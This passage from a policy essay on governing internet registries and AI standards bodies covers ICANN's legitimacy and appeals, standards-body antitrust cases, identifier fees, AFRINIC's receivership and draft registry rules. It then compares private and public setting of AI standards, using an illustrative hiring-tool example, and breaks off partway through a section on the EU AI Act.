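Confidence in ICANN is also lower among people further from the organisation. On a scale from 0 to 4, staff averaged 3.11, the board 3.00 and the community 2.45. People who worked on internet governance but didn't take part in ICANN averaged 2.18. In a separate survey of 860 political and social leaders, about half gave no opinion of ICANN.

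Surveys like this help predict whether a body will last, because people who consider it legitimate are more likely to follow a rule they dislike and less likely to ask a government to take over. But a survey can't establish that the body deserves its authority. A captured organisation might score very well among the companies that captured it, and people who gave up in disgust wouldn't be in the sample. Jongen and Scholte state that they measure what people believe, not whether those people are right.

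### Is attendance a mandate?

Lu Heng thinks bodies like ICANN confuse attendance with authority. In *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, published on CircleID, he distinguishes a stakeholder, who is affected by a decision, from a principal, who can authorise one. ICANN's 85th meeting had 2,195 attendees, but the average session had 47 people in the room. He thinks a discussion among 47 people can be useful but can't bind everyone else.

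Lu is the founder and chief executive of LARUS, a company in the internet address business, and his article recommends its services. He wants registries to stop making rules about the leasing, financing and geography of addresses, a change that would suit a company that makes money from addresses. This conflict of interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check his figures and look for what he leaves out.

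Pari Esfandiari agreed in the comments in July 2026 that participation alone doesn't create legitimacy, and added that representation, accountability, transparency, fair procedure and clearly defined authority all contribute. In her view, a body with no government above it has to keep earning its legitimacy. Lu called this the dangerous step, because it encourages institutions to seek more authority than their technical job requires. Alexander Klimburg's *The Internet's Two Bodies*, written against Mueller, had offered another defence. It draws on the theory of deliberative democracy, which treats discussion as a source of legitimacy alongside voting.

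Lu is right that a meeting of volunteers can't speak for billions of users, but his own solution has a similar problem. He regards network operators as the missing principals because bad decisions harm them. Yet he also reports that only 1,039 of 19,713 eligible members voted at a 2025 general meeting of RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and some neighbouring regions. The registry's members are largely network operators, and about 95% of those eligible didn't vote. Bad decisions also harm people who lease addresses or simply use the internet.

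The dispute matters less when the job is narrow. Few people need to authorise a rule that no two agents may have the same identifier. A rule on which agents may handle money affects far more people who weren't at the meeting, and discussion among the attendees is a poor substitute for the absent people's consent.

### Hydrolevel and Allied Tube

Low turnout also makes capture easier. In two cases that reached the US Supreme Court, companies had used respected standards bodies against a competitor, once through a committee and once through a mass vote.

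Hydrolevel, a small company, made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water fell too low. In 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler code that most US states had made law. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of the code.

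The executive and the committee's chairman helped to draft a letter asking ASME about devices with a time delay, such as Hydrolevel's. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the chairman, who wrote a reply implying that such devices were unsafe. A staff member signed the reply and sent it on ASME's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel later went out of business.

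In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held ASME liable even though ASME hadn't approved the scheme or gained anything from it. The volunteers had acted with the authority that ASME appeared to give them, and the Court thought liability would encourage standards bodies to prevent such abuse. A committee member's unpaid status therefore doesn't excuse the founder of a standards body.

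The second case concerned plastic conduit, or tubing for electrical wires. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt. In 1980 one of the association's expert panels supported a proposal to allow plastic conduit in buildings, but it still needed approval at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, joined other steel interests to defeat it.

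The steel group recruited 230 people to join the association and vote. Allied's recruits included employees who didn't work on electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The group paid more than $100,000 in membership and travel costs, and its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

None of this broke the association's rules. Allied argued that it was only trying to influence governments, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), because the association was a private body and some of those voting had a financial interest in keeping a competitor out. A jury had awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law.

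The two cases suggest some fairly cheap safeguards:

- **Interpretations:** Someone without a stake in the answer should write it, and another person should review it. The body should publish the question, the answer and the names of those who worked on them.
- **Conflicts:** Committee members should declare their employers and clients, and leave the decision when it concerns a direct competitor.
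- **Voting:** New members should wait several months before they can vote, and each corporate group should have one vote however many employees it sends.
- **Balance:** No single interest should hold a majority. The rules for American National Standards normally go further on safety, limiting each interest to a third of the group that decides.
- **Reasons:** A vote that overturns an expert panel should come with a technical explanation that the losing side can challenge.

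These rules would have stopped the steel companies' plan or made it much harder. They wouldn't stop a company from quietly paying the expenses of a consultant or university that appears independent, so declarations of interest should cover funding as well as employment. Committees that write AI standards can have the same weakness.

In 2004, Congress passed a law that lets standards bodies limit their antitrust liability to actual damages, instead of triple, if they follow open and balanced procedures and notify the antitrust authorities. Companies that manipulate a standards body don't get this protection.

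### Who pays for identifiers

A body that everyone has to use can also exploit its users on its own, by charging too much. The clearest examples come from financial identifiers.

A CUSIP is a nine-character code for a share or bond, mostly in the United States and Canada. The American Bankers Association owns the system and has a company run it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) ran it until 2022, when FactSet bought the business for about $1.9 billion. The international code for a US security, the ISIN, is the CUSIP plus a country prefix and a check digit.

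This let S&P charge European banks for US ISINs even when the banks got the codes from another data supplier. The banks could hardly avoid the codes, because trading and reporting systems depend on them. The European Commission took the preliminary view that the charges were unfairly high, because under an international principle such agencies should only recover their costs. In 2011 S&P promised to stop charging banks in Europe for using the codes, and to sell the codes to data suppliers separately from its other data for $15,000 a year. The Commission made those promises binding for five years.

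A proposed class action filed in New York in 2022 makes similar complaints about CUSIP licences, and a judge allowed part of it to proceed the following year. In 2024 US financial regulators proposed a free alternative, FIGI, for data that firms report to them, and the bankers' association objected. FIGI came from Bloomberg, which sells financial data, so choosing a free code can also help a large company.

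The $1.9 billion price suggests how valuable control over a widely used identifier can become. An AI registry's founding document should therefore cap its fees at cost and let anyone copy, store and republish the identifiers without a licence. An outside auditor should check those costs, because the registry could add new ones to justify higher fees. Fees for Legal Entity Identifiers are less contentious, partly because issuers compete and the combined list is free.

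### When one government pays

Public money can make a list free for everyone, but it also makes the list dependent on the government that funds it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a software maker, a security company and a hospital can tell that they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the list under contract with the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

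On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board by letter that the contract would expire the next day. Security specialists around the world were alarmed. Hundreds of other organisations can assign CVE numbers, so the list would not have stopped when the contract expired, but there was no agreed plan for coordinating it. CISA extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment.

Some of the programme's board members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to end the list's dependence on a single government. The EU opened its own database of software flaws a few weeks later. CISA, by contrast, published a plan that September that called for the programme to remain a public good under government leadership and warned against privatising it, although the agency was willing to consider more varied funding. The extension ran to March 2026, and anyone who relies on the list may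 want to check the length and terms of the contract that followed.

The episode was dangerous mainly because so many people relied on a list that one office could stop funding with a day's notice. CISA doesn't appear to have threatened the list to influence its contents.

### A budget for a small registry

Suppose a new registry of AI agents needs $2 million a year. It spends $1,150,000 on staff, $300,000 on hosting and security, $150,000 on checking entries, and $200,000 on legal work, insurance and audits. It saves the remaining $200,000. **All the figures here and in the table are illustrative.**

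| Funding | How it raises $2 million | Largest payers | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 20,000 entries at $100 | One cloud company with 6,000 entries pays $600,000 (30%) | Companies with many entries, or the registry itself if nobody can avoid registering |
| Membership | 8 members at $150,000, 20 at $30,000 and 40 at $5,000 | The top eight pay $1.2 million together (60%) | The top tier, especially if its members act together |
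| Grants | $1.6 million from one agency and $400,000 from a charity | The agency pays 80% | The agency, mostly when the grant is due for renewal |

If the registry were funded by fees on entries, the cloud company could threaten to take its entries elsewhere. That threat is weak if shops and banks refuse unlisted agents, but then the registry could raise its prices. The registry would also have a financial reason to tolerate fraud, since removing 500 fraudulent entries would lose it $50,000. Charging 2,000 organisations $1,000 each would raise the same $2 million in total, and each would pay only 0.05% of it. But $1,000 is a lot for a student project, so the registry would need a cheaper rate for small users and a slightly higher one for everyone else.

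With membership funding, each of the eight top-tier members would provide 7.5% of the registry's income, so it could survive losing one of them but not all eight. The obvious protection is to keep dues separate from votes, for example by limiting the top tier to a third of the board. Some companies might then refuse to pay. But dozens of organisations have joined the Agentic AI Foundation's Gold tier for a share in one board seat, so many will apparently pay for publicity, contacts and early information. The founders should find out how many companies would pay on those terms before they promise anyone control.

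A grant would suit the first few years, when the registry has few entries and no reputation. The agreement should run for several years and require twelve months' notice before funding ends. The funding agency shouldn't choose the directors, to limit its influence and keep the registry from becoming part of the government.

The savings are too small under all three plans. Saving $200,000 a year, the registry would need four and a half years to put aside $900,000, enough for six months' running costs. A founder with a start-up grant should probably set aside that much of it before hiring a full staff.

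## Appeals, removal of the operator and plans for failure

A registry with enough money can still make a bad decision, and anyone harmed by it needs a way to challenge it. ICANN offers several steps, from asking for reasons to going to court. The later steps are slower and more drastic, and some are open only to organised groups.

### The steps at ICANN

ICANN's board publishes its decisions and the reasons for them. Since 2016 the bylaws have also required the advisory committees, including the one for governments, to give written reasons for their advice. Giving reasons takes little effort and makes every later step easier, because an applicant can hardly challenge a mistake without knowing what the board relied on.

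An applicant who disagrees with the reasons has 30 days to ask the board to reconsider. The applicant must argue that the board or staff broke ICANN's rules, ignored important facts or relied on false ones. A committee of directors makes a recommendation, and the full board should decide within 135 days of the request. This process can correct an honest mistake, but directors are unlikely to reverse a decision they made deliberately.

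In an independent review, three outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws. Since 2016 their decisions have bound ICANN, and a court can enforce them. The arbitrators can't award a domain or make the board's commercial choices for it. The bylaws also call for a standing panel, so that each case doesn't have to begin with a search for arbitrators. In 2022 ICANN still hadn't finished setting one up, according to Drazek, Carter and colleagues, who helped design the current system and think well of it.

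ICANN's community can also remove directors. Five bodies, representing address registries, country domains, generic domains, individual users and governments, form the Empowered Community, an association under California law. It has nine powers, including rejecting budgets and inspecting ICANN's records. Three of the five bodies must agree to start an independent review in the community's name. Four must agree to remove the whole board, apart from the chief executive, and no more than one may object.

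As of 2022, the community had never used these powers against the board. Drazek and colleagues regard this as a success, because directors who know about the powers avoid decisions that would provoke their use. They may be right, but the powers would also go unused if the groups found them too cumbersome, or if nobody wanted to risk the chaos of dismissing a board.

The operator of the central registries can be replaced without dismantling ICANN. ICANN controls the operator, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), but PTI is a separate company with its own contract. A review team examines PTI's work on domain names at least every five years, and sooner if serious problems persist. If PTI doesn't improve, a group drawn from across the community can recommend a new operator or a full separation from ICANN. ICANN's board votes on the recommendation, and if it refuses, the Empowered Community can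 make the board reconsider. The IETF and the regional address registries have their own agreements with ICANN and could take their registries elsewhere.

Nobody has tried any of this. A new operator would need trained staff and secure systems from the first day, and the bylaws can't supply those.

The last step is a court, and people who know ICANN well disagree about how much it could do. In CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*, the law professor Joanna Kulesza argues that people ICANN harms get internal review instead of outside adjudication. John Curran, who heads the North American address registry, replied that the law would enforce the Empowered Community's powers. Karl Auerbach, a California lawyer and former ICANN director, doubted this. He thinks an outside group can replace directors but can do little to overturn their decisions.

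If Auerbach is right, the power to dismiss the board is the community's strongest protection, and narrower powers, such as rejecting a budget, are less certain. Neither helps a single applicant who can't persuade three of the five groups to act. Auerbach did win against ICANN on his own when, as a director, he sued to see its financial ledgers. But he had a clear statutory right and was able to wait the 18 months it took.

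### The fight over .africa

In 2012, DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA) and ZA Central Registry (ZACR), a South African non-profit, both applied to run .africa. Because the name covers a continent, an applicant needed support from at least 60% of Africa's governments. The African Union Commission backed ZACR. In April 2013 ICANN's committee of governments objected to DCA's application without giving a reason, and in June the board stopped processing it.

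DCA first asked for reconsideration, which a board committee refused in August 2013, and then started an independent review in October. ICANN signed a contract with ZACR in March 2014, while the review was still pending. In May the review panel ordered ICANN to go no further until the case was over. The panel pointed out that DCA needed emergency relief partly because ICANN had never created the standing panel.

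The panel ruled for DCA on 9 July 2015. It found that ICANN's board had acted inconsistently with the organization's articles and bylaws, largely because the board had accepted the governments' objection without looking into it. The panel recommended that ICANN keep .africa out of the root and let DCA's application continue, and it made ICANN pay the costs of the review. It did not decide who should get the domain, nor did it grant DCA's request for at least 18 more months to collect government support.

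ICANN's board accepted the ruling a week later and restarted the evaluation from where it had stopped. DCA then failed the test of government support, was given a second chance, and failed again in February 2016. In March the board voted to go ahead with ZACR.

By then DCA had sued in California. A federal judge blocked the award of .africa in April 2016, but the case moved to a state court, which refused to continue the block. ZACR's .africa entered the root in February 2017.

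The state court ruled for ICANN in August 2019 without a trial of DCA's main claims. It relied on judicial estoppel, a doctrine that stops a party that has won with one argument from taking the opposite position in another case. DCA had persuaded the review panel that its decision should be binding because applicants had given up their right to sue. The court held that DCA could not now claim that right, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021.

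Sophia Bekele founded DCA and led its bid, so she has a strong interest in how people remember the case. She writes in CircleID that the review uncovered misconduct by ICANN's staff, and that ICANN had advised the African Union to oppose DCA through the committee of governments. No court has tried these allegations, which is her main complaint. She also says that DCA's lawyers told the truth when they said DCA had no other forum.

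The estoppel ruling is easier to defend as law than as a way to run an institution. ICANN's application terms barred lawsuits, yet ICANN had argued before the panel that the panel's decision was only advisory. Together, these positions would have left applicants with no binding remedy. The 2016 reforms fixed half of this problem by making reviews binding.

DCA won the review but did not get the domain. It got a hearing, the panel's costs, a resumed evaluation and a hold on its rival that, with the later court order, lasted for most of three years. A fair process in 2013 might have ended the same way, because DCA lacked the support of enough governments. But ICANN had already signed with ZACR when it resumed the evaluation, and that is unlikely to have encouraged any government to switch its support to DCA.

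Bekele lists other claimants who won little. Dot Registry won its review and $235,000 in costs, but ICANN still denied its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. A case over .persiangulf lasted 11 years and ended in January 2026, after someone noticed that the company bringing it had ceased to exist in 2018. Bekele chose these examples to make a point and doesn't count how often winners got what they wanted. Still, they fit the way the review works, because a panel can find that the board broke its rules, but the board usually makes the new decision.

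### AFRINIC under a receiver

None of these disputes threatened ICANN's existence. AFRINIC, the registry for internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean region, has had much more serious trouble. It is a company in Mauritius that has recorded which network may use which addresses since 2005.

From 2013 AFRINIC allocated about 6.3 million addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company belonging to Lu Heng, the critic of ICANN's attendance figures. AFRINIC tried to reclaim them in 2021, but Cloud Innovation obtained an order blocking this, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. That July a Mauritian court also froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts while Cloud Innovation sought damages. AFRINIC's revenue in 2025 was about $6.3 million, so the order could freeze all its money. A Kenyan industry association appealed for donations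 to keep the registry running. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* records that Cloud Innovation later appealed against the refusal of a new freezing order, then withdrew the appeal in December 2021.

The lawsuits also disrupted board elections. By 2023 AFRINIC had no working board or chief executive, and on 12 September the court appointed a receiver, an outsider who manages a company under the court's supervision. *AFRINIC Recent developments impacts and risks* (2025), by ISPA, South Africa's association of internet providers, describes how the first receiver promised to hold elections and was replaced in February 2025.

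ICANN publicly questioned the fairness of that June's election, and a Tanzanian association cited ICANN's statement to persuade a court to delay the vote, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025). ICANN then went to court, but the judge found that it had no standing. The receiver annulled the vote after objections from several sides, including the Mauritian government, according to ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025). Members finally elected a board in September.

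Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind up AFRINIC and, according to AFRINIC's *Communiqué* (2025), to appoint a liquidator of Cloud Innovation's choice. The company argues that a supervised handover would protect the networks that depend on the registry. But its request would also let AFRINIC's main opponent in court propose who takes charge of the registry.

AFRINIC's accounts look healthy, and it reports reserves of $18.3 million at the end of 2025, or about three and a half years of operating costs. It also called a public policy meeting in Cape Town for 18 November 2026. The board has chosen Mike Silber as chief executive from January 2027, but Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026) reports that the board needed the receiver's consent for the appointment. The receiver had asked the court to release him, but Cloud Innovation had opposed his release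 and wanted a second receiver.

Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC disagree about who AFRINIC's members are. On 11 June 2025, a court ordered that Cloud Innovation's name be added to the official register of members, which could give it voting rights under company law. Eight days later, the court described the company as only a "resource member". The name appeared on the register in October 2026, and the receiver demanded its removal in a notice copied to the prime minister and attorney general. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) relies heavily on Cloud Innovation's documents but also sets out AFRINIC's reading of the rulings.

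The winding-up case is still open. AFRINIC told its members that the court allowed ICANN to join the case in May 2026. A CircleID article by the consultant Emmanuel Vitus cites an unnamed judge and other sources who expect a hearing in February 2027, but Vitus found no published order that fixes the date.

A court should be able to stop a registry from taking back millions of addresses, because that can cut off working networks. AFRINIC's description of Cloud Innovation's lawsuits as frivolous is therefore too simple. The problem is that a dispute over one customer's addresses spread to AFRINIC's bank accounts, its elections and its survival as a company. The registry service has held up better than the company. In October 2024 the NRO, through which the five regional registries coordinate, thanked AFRINIC's staff for keeping operations going.

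### New rules for the regional registries

When AFRINIC got into trouble, the other registries had no agreed way to replace it. The rules dated from 2001 and covered only the recognition of a new registry. Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert* notes that they contained no procedure for withdrawing recognition.

A committee that represents the registries' communities has now drafted one. These are the main steps in the ASO AC's *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries*:

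| Step | Who can start it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Automatic, at least every five years | ICANN or an outside firm checks the registry against all its duties |
| Compliance review | ICANN, most of the other registries, the registry itself, or 15% of its members (1,000 is always enough) | ICANN checks specific duties and can help to draw up a plan for repair |
| Emergency operator | The registry itself, or ICANN with two-thirds of the others | Another organisation runs the service for up to 90 days, renewable |
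| Withdrawal of recognition | ICANN, any registry, or 25% of the registry's members (2,000 is always enough) | ICANN decides, but only if two-thirds of the other registries agree |

With five registries, two-thirds of the others means three of the remaining four. A failing registry must also get a reasonable chance to recover before it loses recognition.

Members will find withdrawal, the last step, hard to start. At RIPE NCC, the European registry, a petition would need 2,000 signatures, nearly twice the number of members who voted at its poorly attended 2025 meeting. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026) defends the high threshold on the grounds that withdrawal is a last resort, and adds that a petition that falls short could still prompt ICANN or another registry to act. A high threshold is sensible for withdrawal, but a compliance review at RIPE NCC would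 need 1,000 signatures, which seems a lot for an inspection.

The rules are not yet in force. ARIN's *ASO AC Delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC* (2026) reports that the drafting committee handed its text to the registries' executives in July 2026 and that a new timeline for the remaining stages would follow. The registries' coordinating body published the text on 1 September, still as a recommended draft (NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps* lists the changes). In March the committee had expected ICANN and the registries to begin approving it in the last quarter of the year. After adoption, existing registries would have three years to meet any duty that is new to them, so even adoption early in 2027 would leave some duties unenforceable until 2030.

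These rules would have helped AFRINIC somewhat. They would require each registry to share its records with an emergency operator in advance, so its members would have less to fear from a sudden collapse. But a registry can't use a repair plan to hold an election that a judge has stopped, and a liquidator answers to the court, whatever ICANN decides. The registries' best option is to sign agreements on their handover duties before any dispute, so that a judge has a clear commitment to enforce.

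### Pressure from the home country

Under the draft rules, a registry must have its headquarters and its legal home in the region it serves. AFRINIC could therefore move to another African country, but not to Switzerland. This requirement keeps a registry close to its members and under the jurisdiction of a government in the region.

In Mauritius the courts have restrained the government as well as AFRINIC. BTW Media, whose coverage favours Cloud Innovation, reported that the Supreme Court had halted an inquiry into AFRINIC sought by the Registrar of Companies. A founder worried about political pressure should therefore consider how independent a country's judges are, as well as the attitudes of its ministers.

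California has put this pressure on ICANN. In 2020 the non-profit Internet Society needed ICANN's consent to sell the operator of .org to a private equity firm. The state's attorney general, who supervises Californian charities, wrote to ICANN urging it to refuse, and the board did so about two weeks later. Drazek and colleagues give some of the credit to the Empowered Community, which could have challenged a different decision, but the attorney general's letter looks like the more direct cause. Many opponents of the sale were pleased, but another official may use the same pressure for something they oppose.

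Under its articles, ICANN can leave California only if three-quarters of its directors and the Empowered Community approve. The rule's designers added it so that a board could not avoid the state's attorney general by moving the organisation elsewhere. ICANN is also subject to US sanctions law and may need a government licence to deal with some people abroad.

In CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* (March 2026), the lawyer Michael Palage warned that approving a proposed reform could provoke a presidential order to reclaim the IANA work. The reform would let a new council withdraw a root server operator's status, and three US government agencies, two of them military, run three of the thirteen root servers. Milton Mueller replied in the comments that the root servers belong to a global system, and that calling them national infrastructure only encourages other governments to demand root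 servers of their own.

Mueller has the better argument about what the servers are for, but Palage's prediction could still come true. A court might well strike down such an order, since the government's contract with ICANN ended in 2016. But ICANN, PTI and Verisign all work from the United States, so the order could do a lot of damage before a judge ruled. Network operators abroad could point their resolvers at another root, but that could split the system they wanted to protect.

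### A continuity checklist for an AI registry

A registry of AI models or agents should settle the following five points before it accepts its first entry. The time limits are suggestions.

1. **Data escrow.** Two independent custodians in different countries should hold current copies of the whole register, including private contact details and the history of changes. Their contracts should say when they must release the data, for example after three days without service or on the appointment of a liquidator. Escrow would have eased the fear that AFRINIC's liquidation could put the record of Africa's addresses in an opponent's hands. An agent registry needs fresher copies than AFRINIC does. Addresses go on working for weeks if nobody edits the record, but a shop that checks an agent before each order would notice an outage within minutes.

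2. **A successor named in advance.** Another organisation should agree in writing to run the register for six months if the operator fails, and should practise doing so every year. It shouldn't be a large AI developer with its own entries to protect. AFRINIC had no such stand-in when its board disappeared, and the CVE list of software flaws had no agreed plan when its funding nearly ran out. Naming a successor early also gives a hostile litigant less to gain from asking for a liquidator of its choice.

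3. **Funds in reserve.** The registry should hold its reserve of six months' running costs in a separate trust that can pay only for keeping the register available. AFRINIC's frozen accounts show why the separation matters, since even its present $18.3 million would be little use if a court froze all of it. The founders have to set up the trust before any dispute begins, because a judge may treat a later transfer as an attempt to hide money from creditors.

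4. **A time limit on appeals.** The registry could have 14 days to reconsider a decision, and a panel appointed in advance could have 90 days to review it. The panel should be able to suspend the decision, cancel it and send it to different people for a new one within 30 days. This would have spared DCA some of its eight years of proceedings and the problem of returning to the board it had just beaten. The registry should also drop any ban on lawsuits over matters that the panel can't hear. The danger of short limits is that a well-funded company can prepare faster than a small one, so the panel should be free to grant one extension.

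5. **A choice of legal home.** The founders should compare how quickly each country's courts work, what they can freeze, and whether ministers can order an inquiry or install a manager. They should also write down how the registry could move, and require a large majority for it. A better choice might have limited AFRINIC's paralysis, and a workable exit would ease the fear of an American order against ICANN. A registry that moves to Geneva but keeps its servers and staff in California has gained very little, so the backup copies, the successor and part of the reserve should be in a second country from the start.

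## Judging a private body for AI standards

A published standard stays usable even if the organisation that wrote it collapses, so continuity matters less for standards than for a register. A standard's content matters more, because some AI standards describe file formats while others set how much harm is acceptable, and a private body has a much better claim to decide on formats.

### Formats, measurement methods and risk limits

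Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to choose which job applicants get an interview. Three kinds of standard could apply:

- **Formats** let systems connect or exchange information. One might specify which fields a test report on the tool must contain.
- **Measurement methods** specify how to test something so that two laboratories get comparable results. One might explain how to work out the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
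- **Risk limits** specify how much of a bad outcome is acceptable, such as rejecting at most 10% of qualified applicants.

If a format is bad, systems fail to connect, engineers notice quickly, and most of the people inconvenienced are the ones who chose it. A bad measurement method can survive for years because it still produces numbers. No experiment can establish that 10% is the right risk limit. In hiring, for example, the employer saves money and the rejected applicants bear the errors, so someone has to weigh the savings against the harm to applicants.

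*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) uses a longer list that includes terminology and management standards. A management standard sets out how a company should organise its work, for example by requiring someone to review risks before a product goes on sale. It can require a company to have a risk limit without specifying the limit.

In Fort's view, standards for connecting systems suit a worldwide membership, while safety thresholds for the most advanced models suit a smaller group of like-minded governments. This makes sense, because countries can agree on a format without sharing an attitude to risk.

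### How the IETF and W3C divide the work on formats

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes standards for the protocols underneath them. Both now work on AI. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less duplication than people might expect.

One IETF group is designing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, for example in robots.txt, a file in which websites leave instructions for automated visitors. The group doesn't try to enforce those preferences or check whether an AI company respected them. Another IETF group is working on a way to prove cryptographically which program is visiting a site. W3C's groups work more on the browser, for example an interface that lets a web page run a machine-learning model on the visitor's device.

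None of these groups needs any authority over AI companies, because adoption is voluntary.

Even so, a format can involve choices about values. A newspaper that wants to appear in AI search results but not in training data can say so only if the format has separate terms for the two. EU copyright law lets rights holders refuse some kinds of data mining through a machine-readable notice, so a line in robots.txt could have legal consequences. But the legislature sets those consequences, and the IETF only has to make the publisher's statement clear.

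### Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo would extend private standards well beyond formats, to tests for bias and how companies manage risk. (This is Alexander Mueller, not the Milton Mueller who wrote about rival roots.) They compare private standards with government regulation on four points and concede a weakness on each.

Voluntary standards can compete, so bad ones tend to lose. Many people once expected devices to connect to local networks over Bluetooth, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies compete too. In the mid-1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew frustrated with the IETF's slow debates and left to form W3C. A regulator's specification, by contrast, binds everyone until the regulator changes it, even if it proves poor.

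The weakness is that companies may ignore a standard that costs them money. Mueller and Yoo give the example of standards against algorithmic bias, which may not help a company's profits, at least in the short term. Companies could also take their work to whichever body is most lenient. Mueller and Yoo think that lawsuits, bad publicity and the threat of regulation would discourage this.

**Expertise.** The people who build AI systems know most about how those systems fail, and governments struggle to hire them when a new PhD can earn up to $800,000. But the companies that employ them can use the same knowledge to write rules that suit themselves, and charities often can't afford to follow the body's work. Mueller and Yoo reply that chip makers, cloud companies and model developers want different things, which makes it harder for any one group to dominate.

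**Speed.** EU officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act assuming that each AI system would have one purpose. Then ChatGPT became popular and lawmakers had to overhaul the draft. Engineers in the industry would probably have anticipated this. But a standards body can move too early. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) designed a complete system for computer networks before anyone had properly tested it. Many governments supported it, but it lost to the simpler protocols that the IETF had already made work.

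**Scale.** A company can follow the same private standard in every country, whereas a law normally applies only within its own jurisdiction. Mueller and Yoo accept that AI needs this uniformity less than the internet does, since two AI systems can meet different requirements without disrupting each other. They also expect powerful governments to interfere.

The argument for a private body is strong for formats but weaker for risk limits, because the pressures that are supposed to make companies act responsibly on risk, such as discrimination law and the threat of regulation, mostly come from the state.

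### Hadfield and Clark's objection

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, agree that governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, but they think handing the job to industry creates a "democratic deficit". Many decisions about AI trade efficiency against people's welfare or a country's stability, and Hadfield and Clark want people who answer to voters to make them.

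Their alternative is a market in regulation. A government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would audit them and could withhold a licence. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a regulator might oversee, so he has a stake in the design.

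Both sides accept that standards aren't purely technical. Mueller and Yoo note that a benchmark for bias involves a judgement about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. They think a private body can make that judgement legitimately if it includes enough of the people affected. Hadfield and Clark think a fair process inside a private body isn't enough.

### Setting an error rate for a hiring tool

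A single requirement makes the disagreement easier to assess. Suppose that a standard has to specify an acceptable error rate for the hiring tool, and that engineers test the tool on two groups of applicants. **The figures are illustrative.**

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 50 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
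| Unqualified applicants accepted | 50 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Total accepted | 500 (50%) | 260 (26%) |

The tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, so it is fair by that measure. But group B's acceptance rate is only 52% of group A's. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a figure below 80% counts as evidence of discrimination.

To reach 80%, the tool would have to accept 400 people from group B. If it still accepted the same 180 qualified people, it would also accept 220 unqualified ones. That is 27.5% of the unqualified applicants in group B, compared with 10% in group A. The tool can't pass both tests unless it changes how it treats one of the groups. Engineers can calculate either measure, but they aren't trained to decide which one an employer should satisfy. They also need someone to define "qualified". If they use past managers' ratings, they may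 copy those managers' prejudices.

Choosing the measurement method therefore involves a value judgment, and so does setting the limit. In this example, cutting the rejection rate for qualified applicants from 10% to 5% would spare 35 people, but it would probably also send more unqualified people to interview, which would take up more of the employer's time.

Competition between standards does little to protect job applicants from faulty hiring software. The employer and the software company choose which standard to follow, and a rejected applicant seldom learns that the tool made a mistake, so a lenient standard could win the market. Mueller and Yoo would point to discrimination law as a safeguard, but then a legislature or court, rather than the private body, has set the limit.

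Hadfield and Clark's scheme has the same gap. They suggest that a government could set outcomes such as a ban on hiring practices with an "unjustifiable disparate impact" on protected groups, but someone still has to decide which disparities are justifiable. If the government leaves that to the licensed regulators, employers will be tempted to hire the most lenient one. The scheme solves the democratic problem only if the government chooses the measure and the threshold, or reviews the regulators' choices closely.

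New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2025). The city's rules tell auditors how to compare acceptance rates between groups but set no limit on the gap, so an employer can publish a large one and keep using the tool. Researchers who checked 391 employers after the law took effect found audit reports from only 18, though some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers.

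Elected governments also change policy. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules based on gaps of this kind between groups. A company that wants stable rules might therefore prefer a private committee. But voters can punish a president for such a decision, and they have no similar power over committee members.

### How a private standard gains legal effect in the EU

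The European Union has tried to combine public law with private standards. Its AI Act states requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. These are private associations of national standards bodies. The process has five steps:

1. The Act sets a requirement. For example, a provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable".
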